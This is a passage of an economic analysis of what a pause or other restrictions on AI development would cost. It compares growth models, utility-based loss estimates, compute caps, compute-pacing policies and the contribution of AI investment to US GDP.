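Even at a normal discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of the annual loss grows by about 24 percent a year, because the loss itself grows by 30 percent. The discounted total comes to 9 years of today's output over a ten-year horizon, 85 over 20 years and 726 over 30. Whenever growth stays above the discount rate, the total rises without limit as the horizon lengthens. A related problem is one reason Epoch AI's model doesn't let AI improve technology in general. Including that effect would often have made future consumption unbounded.

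An unlimited loss would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a single day's delay. The calculation gives this absurd answer because it values an extra dollar equally for people today and for people a thousand times richer. Economists usually assume that extra income matters less as people get richer, and *GATE* uses a standard formula for this:

```
Utility = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)
```

Utility is a measure of wellbeing, c is a person's consumption, and η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as the person consumes more. When η is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million.

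With 30 percent growth, a one-year delay then reduces utility by the same amount every year, ln(1.3) or about 0.26, even though the loss in dollars keeps growing. The table shows the total loss without discounting, assuming consumption rises in line with output. It converts utility into years of today's output based on how much utility a little extra income adds today.

| Value of extra income | Loss over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
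|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 12.8 | 189 | about 500,000 |
| Falls as people get richer (η = 1, logarithmic) | 2.6 | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Falls faster (η = 2) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

With logarithmic utility, the loss still grows with the horizon, but any discounting of future wellbeing keeps it finite. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year and a growth rate of 30 percent, the total loss over all future years is 13.1 years of today's output. Raising the growth rate to 100 percent increases it only to 34.7 years. When η is 2, the loss never exceeds one year of today's output, however fast the economy grows.

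In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, logarithmic utility with a 2 percent discount on wellbeing is equivalent to discounting money by about 33 percent a year. Combining explosive growth with a 5 percent discount rate on money therefore assumes that people value extra wealth almost as much after they become enormously rich, which is hard to defend for an average person. The loss from a delay also depends on who would have gained. It would be larger than in the logarithmic estimates if the gains from the boom would have gone largely to people who are poor today, and smaller if they would have gone mostly to the owners of chips.

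### Why double-digit growth may not come soon

Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect an explosion in what AI can do, but not in GDP. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline. They bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They also point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

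They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before choosing a growth rate. Someone who expects incomes to double in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, incomes would be ten times today's after 15 years and a hundred times after 30.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers, but they doubt the assumptions behind it, all of which have to hold. AI would have to automate work quickly throughout the economy, including research, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Somebody would have to buy the extra output, companies would have to invest in producing it, and AI-driven cyber incidents would have to destroy little of the value.

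The assumption about spending is probably the most important. As AI makes some things cheap, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on them, so overall growth depends more on what AI can't do. Ben Jones, a Northwestern University economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, argued that the more technologies improve, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do". Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes his review.

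Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this effect. Suppose people still have to do a fraction f of all tasks, AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, and everyone moves to the human tasks. Output is then multiplied by f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task substitutes for another. The table shows the results for several values (own arithmetic).

| Share of tasks people still do | Output multiplied by (ρ = −0.65) | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
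|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 34 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 346 | 100 | 32 |

Epoch AI's model uses −0.65 by default. Estimates of how well machines substitute for workers in the US economy imply values between −1.2 and −0.14, so −2 is a pessimistic choice, although these estimates may be a poor guide to how well tasks substitute for one another. Even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, output would rise at least eightfold in all three columns. Whether that counts as explosive depends on how long the rise takes, since an eightfold rise averages at least 30 percent a year only if it happens within about eight years.

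The formula gives the final level of output, but bottlenecks also affect growth along the way. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth by shifting work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But if human tasks are holding output back, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, so growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. That is true, but the result then depends on rapid automation, which is what the sceptics doubt.

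Some research has to wait for earlier results, which could limit how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Standard models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* drops this assumption and still finds a technological explosion likely if AI automates research.

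A different worry is that nobody will be able to buy what AI produces. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford's argument that a mass-market economy must decline if most workers lose their incomes, because workers are also its customers. This would limit growth if the owners of AI neither spent nor invested the income workers had lost. If they invested it in more chips and power stations, output could keep rising while many people became poorer.

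Physical limits seem less pressing. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up land covers 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million habitable square kilometres. They infer that output could grow about a hundredfold even if people used energy and land no more efficiently. At 30 percent annual growth, that would take almost 18 years. Over the next decade, the speed of building factories, power stations and robots matters more. China sustained growth of around 10 percent and reached about 15 percent at its peak, but it was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. The economist Samuel Hammond argues that countries at the technological frontier already struggle to sustain 3 percent.

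In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu answers that growth today is also far faster than before the Industrial Revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. These precedents show that large accelerations can happen, but both were much slower than the one Moll and Imas dispute.

Slow adoption could spread the gains over so many years that growth never reached 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this in principle, but note that the last tasks left to people are the most valuable to automate, because they limit total output. Even if AI took over 1 percent of tasks every year, growth would start slowly and become very fast towards the end. They consider 30 to 40 years about the slowest plausible transition. They base this estimate mainly on how much computing power AI would need, and give less weight to how long organisations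 and regulators would take to let AI do the work.

They think each objection is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at only about even, partly because the small chances of several obstacles add up. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so an economist could accept both positions and expect no explosive growth before 2040.

That timing greatly affects the cost of a pause in the next few years. Suppose ordinary growth is 2 percent and AI raises it to 4.7 percent. Over 15 years, a one-year delay to AI's effect costs about 57 percent of today's annual output. If AI instead raises growth to 30 percent, the same delay costs 47 times today's annual output, about 80 times the loss in the first case. With logarithmic utility, the losses are 0.4 and 3.6 years of today's output, so the second is only nine times the first.

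### Would a pause postpone the explosion or prevent it?

If physical limits eventually stopped growth, explosive growth would amount to a very large level effect, and its final size would matter more than its speed. If output rose a hundredfold, a one-year delay would cost 99 years of today's output without discounting, or 4.6 years with logarithmic utility.

If people discount future wellbeing by 2 percent a year, permanently losing explosive growth would cost 51 times as much as delaying it by one year. Raising the growth rate from 30 to 100 percent multiplied the cost of a delay by only 2.6 under logarithmic utility. A 2 percent chance that a one-year pause would prevent explosive growth forever would therefore double the pause's expected cost. The same arithmetic can favour a pause if it could prevent a catastrophe that would permanently end growth.

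Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation would probably only delay explosive growth. Chips keep getting cheaper, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. According to two estimates for computer vision, that requirement halves every 9 to 16 months. A government could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs for some time, but over several decades it would have to monitor more and more computers, and nearly every country would have to cooperate. The potential wealth and military power would give countries strong reasons to cheat.

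Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints for decades, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This is weak evidence about a joint pause, because England went on using the machines itself and rival countries could see the benefits. Nuclear power suggests that restrictions can last, since governments have restricted it heavily for decades despite its benefits. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, because the rewards for developing AI are much larger than those for nuclear power. If they are right, a pause of a year or two is unlikely to become permanent by accident.

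A short pause might delay explosive growth by less than the length of the pause. Slow adoption, which lowers the cost of a pause on mainstream forecasts, would also lower it here if robots, power stations or institutions were going to hold growth back until the 2040s anyway. Alternatively, existing models might already be capable enough to start the feedback loop. A halt to frontier training would then slow the loop without stopping it, because companies could still build more chips and run more copies of the models they had.

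## How much is lost if only part of AI development is restricted?

Most proposals for restraint would leave much of AI development legal. A government could ban autonomous agents but allow assistive tools, cap developers' computing power, or require them to use more of it for safety. Existing estimates suggest that a ban on agents lasting until 2045 would cost between one and three times annual GDP, while the cheapest forms of pacing would reduce the AI services customers receive over five years by a few percent. The cost of a compute cap is harder to estimate, but studies of AI research give a rough idea of how much progress a cap would prevent.

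### A lasting limit to assistive tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the US research institute RAND, compares two scenarios for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI systems work on their own at least as well as people do, and companies can run as many copies as their hardware allows.

```
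Tool World:    Y = K^0.35 × [ A × H ]^0.65
Agent World:   Y = K^0.35 × [ A × (H + ω × N) ]^0.65
```

Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people. Companies spend part of GDP on computing hardware, and N rises in proportion to the hardware they own. Hardware gets 15 percent cheaper every year until it costs a hundredth of its 2025 price. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also raise the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports, which roughly represents AI that builds more AI.

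As in the models of explosive growth, research improves technology but ideas get harder to find. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, AI agents become researchers, each equivalent to 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows most of these numbers, and Sytsma labels some of them pure speculation. He therefore ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). Two of the inputs that affect the results most are spending on computing hardware, which varies from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP, and the number of agents that a unit of hardware supports, which varies a thousandfold.

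| | Average annual growth, mean of runs | Median of runs | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2.6 points in the median run. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because agents in those runs are scarce and not very productive.

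In different places, the study puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at about three, 3.6 and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. Its results table supports 3.55. These ratios are all averages, raised by a few runs with explosive growth, some of which end with output several orders of magnitude higher. At the median growth rates, the ratio would be only about 1.7 (own arithmetic).

Sytsma converts the gap into a cost by calculating how much extra output Tool World would need for a planner to value both worlds equally. The planner discounts future output by 8 percent a year and dislikes risk, so a small chance of enormous wealth counts for less than its average value. The table gives this extra output in years of 2025 GDP and as a percentage of Tool World's total discounted output through 2045.

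| Planner's aversion to risk | Boost Tool World needs, in years of 2025 GDP | As a share of its discounted output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 (high) | 1.2 | 10% |

For the United States, 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP is roughly $36 trillion to $84 trillion (own arithmetic). The cost is not higher, even though the economy would otherwise be three or four times larger, because in most runs the two scenarios take 10 to 15 years to diverge, and at an 8 percent discount rate a dollar in 2045 is worth 21 cents in 2025. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the cost would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP.

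Two assumptions probably make the estimated cost too high. In the equations, AI tools help only researchers, so software that helps a lawyer draft contracts faster adds nothing directly to output. That is why 20 years of AI tools make Tool World just 3 percent richer than a world without AI. Aghion and Bunel expected more than twice that gain within ten years from models like GPT-4. The second assumption is that agents can replace people in every kind of work, so a shortage of human labor never limits Agent World's growth. The equations also leave out layoffs and energy shortages, which could slow the transition.

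The agents in Agent World are also assumed to be safe, so the estimate is the cost of giving them up, before subtracting any harm a ban would prevent. Sytsma considers 1.2 years of GDP a relatively modest cost, given that the danger includes human extinction.

A government might instead allow a limited number of agents. In runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, growth by 2045 is more than 15 percentage points a year faster than in Tool World (elsewhere Sytsma reports 25 and 30 points). Where they make up less than a quarter, the gain is small. Sytsma infers that partial adoption might capture only a fraction of the benefit. But he grouped the runs by the share of researchers that ended up being agents, and cheaper agents raise both that share and growth. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a law limited the number of agents in a particular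 economy.

### What delaying agents would cost

Sytsma also estimates how much Agent World would gain, in years of 2025 GDP, if agents could start multiplying one year earlier.

| Discount rate | Median run | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

At 8 percent, each month is worth about 5 percent of a year's GDP in the median run, or about 0.6 of a year's GDP for a full year. This overstates what agents contribute, because the calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without them. For an economy growing 2 percent a year without agents, the same calculation gives about 0.2 (own arithmetic), so agents account for perhaps 0.4 of the 0.6.

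Sytsma divides 1.2 years of GDP by 5 percent a month and concludes that a safety measure that delays agents by 24 months or more would cost more than the threshold for choosing Tool World. This would mean that a two-year delay costs as much as having no agents until 2045, which can't be right, since an economy that gets agents two years late still has them for most of the period. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 1.2 is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the best runs, while the 5 percent is for the median run and includes ordinary growth.

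### How much research fits under a compute cap?

Developers improve AI by training models with more compute and by finding algorithms that use compute more efficiently. A cap on compute directly blocks the first route. Whether it also blocks the second depends on how much compute researchers need to discover and test new algorithms.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training. He used the paper that introduced each innovation to add up the computation in its experiments and note how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under caps of various sizes.

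About half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have fitted under a hardware cap of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that large developers use by the thousand. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculations. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method of spreading a model across many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s (own arithmetic), so the hardware cap would have blocked it even though the cap on total operations would have allowed it.

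Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but his data suggest that caps would affect recent research more. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount rose about two and a half times a year. All eight innovations from 2024 would have exceeded the GPT-2 cap, and seven of them used over a thousand times as much computation as the Transformer experiments (own count from his list). He projects that by 2028, half of new innovations would need more than roughly 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research considerably, though it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

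His count could be too high or too low. It omits failed experiments and the later work of showing that an idea works at scale, so the true requirements were probably higher. But researchers under a cap would also use fewer resources, for example by stopping unpromising experiments sooner. The list leaves out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the later stages of training that teach models to reason.

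Other research suggests that caps would have a larger effect. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better algorithms have mostly helped developers who train at very large scale, so a limit on compute would make new algorithms less useful and harder to discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may instead have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs, in which case a lasting cap could redirect their work towards small ones.

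*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on compute alone. It measures capability by how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In this model, if compute for research and training grows half as fast, this task length also grows half as fast. If compute stopped growing, AI would eventually stop improving.

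The researchers tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies. The length of tasks the language models could complete rose with compute roughly as predicted, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers don't consider this decisive. Their model also assumes that AI can't speed up AI research without more compute, but many people who want a pause fear that it can.

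### From slower research to a cost

These findings allow a rough estimate of the cost in the toy economy, which produces 100 a year and gains 8 from AI. Suppose a cap freezes training compute for one year. Without the cap, compute would have grown fivefold, the recent rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If every doubling of compute or of algorithmic efficiency improves AI by the same amount, progress under the cap depends on how much algorithms keep improving while compute is frozen. The costs below are this report's own calculations.

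| Algorithms under the cap | Speed of AI progress, compared with no cap | Cost of a one-year cap | Cost of a one-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improving 60-fold a year | 72% | 2.3 | 8 |
| Keep improving 3-fold a year | 41% | 4.8 | 8 |
| Stop improving | 0% | 8 | 8 |

The costs apply to gains that would have arrived after the cap ended, assuming that progress then returns to its normal speed. If companies kept buying chips during the cap and used them all once it ended, they could catch up and the loss would be smaller.

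The cap costs less than a halt only because AI keeps improving under it. If a government kept lowering the cap to hold capability down, each reduction would bring the cost closer to that of a halt. *The Closing Window* warns that this approach could eventually fail if developers could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip.

The cost also depends on what the cap covers. A limit on the size of a training run leaves companies free to serve customers with their existing models. But a company could no longer serve millions of users if it could own only eight H100s, or if the cap counted every operation its chips performed. Such a cap would probably cost more in its first year than a complete halt to frontier training, because the economy would also lose most of the AI it already has.

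Compute growth may slow without any law. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates already look late because they assume that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Even so, if companies would run short of money or power anyway, part of the delay attributed to a cap would happen without it.

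### Pacing

A pacing rule changes how companies divide their compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that uses compute to serve customers, make its models more capable and make them safer. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

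In simplified form, the main relationships are:

```
Speed of capability research  ∝  (model's research ability) × (compute for capability research)^0.5
Value of customer services    ∝  (model quality × compute for customers)^0.5
Monthly risk of catastrophe   =  (risk from running models + risk from advancing them) × e^(−S)
```

Safety research adds to S, the stock of safety knowledge. Because of the square roots, four times the compute only doubles research speed or the value of services. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI.

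The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country could overtake the laboratory during a longer delay.

Gan studies a policy in which a laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year, then develops the same series of models as it would have at full speed, only later. Because total compute doubles every six months, the laboratory has four times as much after a year. Capability research that would have taken 50 percent of its compute then takes 12.5 percent, and much of the rest can go to safety.

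In the strictest version, the laboratory spends a year on safety research and then gives safety all the compute that capability research doesn't need. Customers get nothing for 30 months. In the version with the smallest loss that still keeps both promises, the safety phase lasts seven and a half months, after which 21 percent of compute goes to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The last row of the table shows a variation in which the laboratory stops only capability research for a year and keeps serving customers. The service losses in that row are this report's own calculations from the published equations.

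| Policy | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Strictest version | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| Cheapest version that keeps both promises | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Year-long halt to capability research only | about 35% | about 3.5% | 15% |

The strictest version is designed to keep both promises even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as expected. In that case, it leaves an 8 percent risk, which Gan reports alongside the 13 percent loss.

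The five-year percentages are small because AI services grow so quickly. At full speed, customers receive almost 14 times as much value over five years as over the first two. A 4.1 percent loss over five years therefore means losing a little over half of the first two years' services and almost nothing afterwards (own arithmetic). The policy would be extremely expensive for a business that depended on AI in the first two years.

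Part of the cost comes from shutting down existing services, which most pause proposals would not do. The option in the last row keeps those services running and still removes most of the risk, but it exceeds the monthly ceiling near the end, when the models are most capable.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The inputs are judgments, mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. One of them is the 75 percent risk at full speed, whereas surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. With a starting risk of 10 percent, and the ceiling lowered in proportion, the cheapest version would cost customers the same but reduce the risk to about 0.6 percent, a cut of about 9 percentage points instead of 67 (own arithmetic).

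The productivity of safety research matters even more, and nobody has measured it. Gan inferred it from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a stricter safety regime would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. If safety research were really half as productive, no policy could keep both promises. If it achieved nothing, some forms of slowing down would increase the risk, because the laboratory would run dangerous models for longer. Rules that set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points.

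*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models a milder kind of pacing that takes the extra compute for safety from customers and leaves capability research alone, so new models aren't delayed. Customers lose 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If both papers value services in the same way, the loss is about 0.4 percent of five-year value (own arithmetic). The first third of the risk reduction therefore costs very little in this model, though it still leaves about an even chance of catastrophe.

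Neither paper converts services into dollars or GDP, so their percentages can't be added to RAND's estimate. Both also assume that companies obey the rules and that compute keeps growing despite the restrictions. A company that expected to lose 30 months of sales might well stop building data centres, and then the catch-up that keeps five-year losses low wouldn't happen.

### What existing models could still deliver

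Companies can keep adopting existing models unless a restriction also limits inference. Anthropic's economic scenarios provide a way to estimate the value of this adoption.

The calculation assumes that models stop improving in mid-2026 and that AI never affects more than the 14 percent of tasks it affected then. It also assumes that people's use of AI on those tasks still rises as each scenario predicts, to between 20 and 60 percent of occasions by 2030, and that each use continues to raise productivity by 35 percent. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

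| Scenario | Productivity gain by 2030 | Gain with models frozen in mid-2026 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Substantial | 3.1% | 1.0% | 32% |
| Extreme | 13.4% | 1.5% | 11% |

The larger the gains someone expects from AI, the smaller the share that existing models could replace during a freeze. In the modest scenario, even a freeze of three and a half years would cost little. In the extreme scenario, existing models would deliver more in absolute terms because people would use them more, but they would replace only a ninth of the gain.

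If each use instead raised productivity by 57 percent, the 2030 figure in the substantial scenario, existing models would deliver almost half of that scenario's gain. Better software built around the models could raise productivity this much and also make them useful for more tasks.

The evidence fairly consistently shows that adoption lags behind capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many enterprises struggle to adopt AI successfully and that consumers' trust in it is still low on average. Sytsma also describes adoption as uneven across businesses and kinds of work. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection, about 60 percent of AI's effect on GDP by 2075 arrives after 2035 (own arithmetic). A pause of a year or two in the 2020s would affect little of that if companies kept adopting AI at the same rate.

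Companies might not keep adopting AI at the same rate during a pause, depending on why adoption is slow. If they mainly need time to retrain staff and reorganise their work, they can do that during the pause and will be readier for better models when it ends. But if they struggle because current models make too many mistakes, they are waiting for better models, and a pause would delay adoption as well.

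## What would a pause do to investment and stock markets in its first years?

Besides delaying AI's benefits, a pause could hurt the US economy almost at once if companies cancelled data centres and shareholders who had lost money spent less. Much AI investment goes on imported equipment, which weakens the argument, often made by opponents of a slowdown, that US growth depends on AI investment. After subtracting imports, AI investment recently supplied between about a fifth and a little over a third of US growth. Losing some of it would probably slow the economy without causing a recession, though a large enough fall in share prices could cause one.

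### How much growth comes from AI investment?

In May 2026, two months after leaving the White House, David Sacks wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He put AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75 percent. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) gets almost the same share from official data. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2 percent growth.

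These figures include everything companies buy, including imports, while GDP includes only what a country produces. Suppose a company spends $120 million on a data centre, $100 million of it on servers from Taiwan. US investment rises by $120 million and imports by $100 million, so GDP rises by only $20 million. If a pause cancelled the project, US GDP would fall by $20 million and Taiwan would lose $100 million of exports.

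Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated how much subtracting imports changes AI's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2026. *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, a column by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports his results. Computer spending contributed 1.7 points of the 2 percent growth before subtracting imports, but only 0.4 points afterwards, so AI's share of growth falls from 85 percent to 20 percent (own arithmetic). If this spending had stayed flat, the economy would have grown by about 1.6 percent. A prediction that ignored imports would have been 0.3 percent, close to the standstill Sacks described.

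Shares of growth are also unreliable because statisticians keep revising the total. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), which compiles US GDP, initially estimated first-quarter growth at 2.0 percent, then lowered it to 1.6 percent, which is less than Tedeschi's 1.7 points. By July the figure was 2.1 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

Three other estimates also show how much imports matter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Board, combines computers with software, data-centre buildings and power facilities. Axios reports its quarterly figures. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), from the Dutch bank ING, calculates the share. The investment firm PIMCO made an earlier estimate for 2025.

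| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Knightley | Year to mid-2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| PIMCO | First half of 2025 | about 1 point | about 0.5 points |

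Soto and colleagues probably subtract too little. They count only a fraction of computer imports, based on the mix of capital and consumer goods in US trade as a whole, because official statistics don't separate computers imported for businesses from those imported for consumers. Servers are almost all capital goods, so the true fraction should be higher. But every estimate in the table includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers. Knightley's figure is the most useful guide to a typical year, because imports swing widely from quarter to quarter.

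The higher shares of GDP growth attributed to AI investment in the news are closer to the estimates made before subtracting imports. In September, Bloomberg Economics estimated the share at about half. In November, Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributed 1.3 percentage points of the economy's roughly 2 percent growth over three quarters to AI investment.

Economic growth then picked up to an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). A blog post, Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), gives the revised growth rate as 4.3 percent. Business investment contributed about 2 percentage points of that, but imports of all kinds subtracted about 2.6.

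### What if companies built fewer data centres?

AI investment adds to growth only when it increases. If it stayed at its current level, it would contribute nothing, and if it fell, it would subtract from growth. The size of the loss depends on how much companies are spending when a pause begins and how far they cut back.

Goldman Sachs expects US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to exceed $900 billion a year by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). That is a little under 3 percent of GDP. Suppose a pause halved this spending within a year. In the estimates for 2026, between 24 and 82 percent of AI's contribution to growth remains after subtracting imports. If the same percentages applied to the cancelled spending, US GDP would fall by about 0.3 to 1.1 percent (own arithmetic). This excludes further spending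 cuts by people who lost income and any support from the central bank.

Capital Economics, a research firm, expects a loss near the bottom of that range. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated in November 2026 that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) also gives his colleague Stephen Brown's reasoning. Data centres take a long time to build, so work would continue on current projects even if companies planned fewer new ones. Foreign suppliers, particularly in Taiwan and Korea, would absorb much of the loss, and US technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they would have few to lay off. Construction jobs would also disappear, but in relatively few places. Ip notes that 33 counties contain 72 percent of data centres.

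A pullback would also free resources that other industries want. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters to early 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers because they are working on data centres. If that work ran out, some of those workers could build houses or factories instead, though people may not want more houses as the economy weakens.

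A pause might also lower interest rates. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, partly blames AI companies' borrowing for a rise of about 1 percentage point in long-term rates across developed economies during 2026. He estimates that this rise will reduce GDP by 0.6 percent if it lasts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Baker is less sure that AI borrowing explains the rise and suggests that investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher.

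Some of the boost from AI would fade even without a pause. Hatzius expects it to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, because investment will grow more slowly relative to GDP. Goldman forecasts that AI investment will add 0.6 points to growth in 2027, or only 0.2 points without semiconductors, which official investment statistics undercount. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028. If it is right, people would blame a pause starting that year for cancellations that would have happened anyway.

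### A pause is not a collapse in demand

Capital Economics analysed a pullback in investment, not a legal pause, and Brown's conclusion depends on demand for AI services staying firm. That demand might well stay firm under a pause that restricts only frontier development. Companies would still need data centres to run existing models, and they could use some of their training chips for this.

Demand for AI would collapse if customers stopped paying for it because it didn't earn them enough. Companies would then have little use for their data centres, whatever the law allowed. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, thinks this is a real risk. Lichtenberg reports Slok's argument that AI has produced no financial payoff for large US companies outside technology, which are starting to see their AI bills as a cost to cut. In August, before the laboratories called for a slowdown, Slok warned that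 the Nasdaq 100 share index could fall by as much as 50 percent if AI spending doesn't pay off, NDTV reports.

Like Mikhailov, Slok thinks mainstream companies don't need the latest model. If so, the laboratories would lose few of those customers during a pause, but it would do more harm to start-ups, which he says are spending more and more on AI, and to any laboratory that had promised investors rapid growth from much better models.

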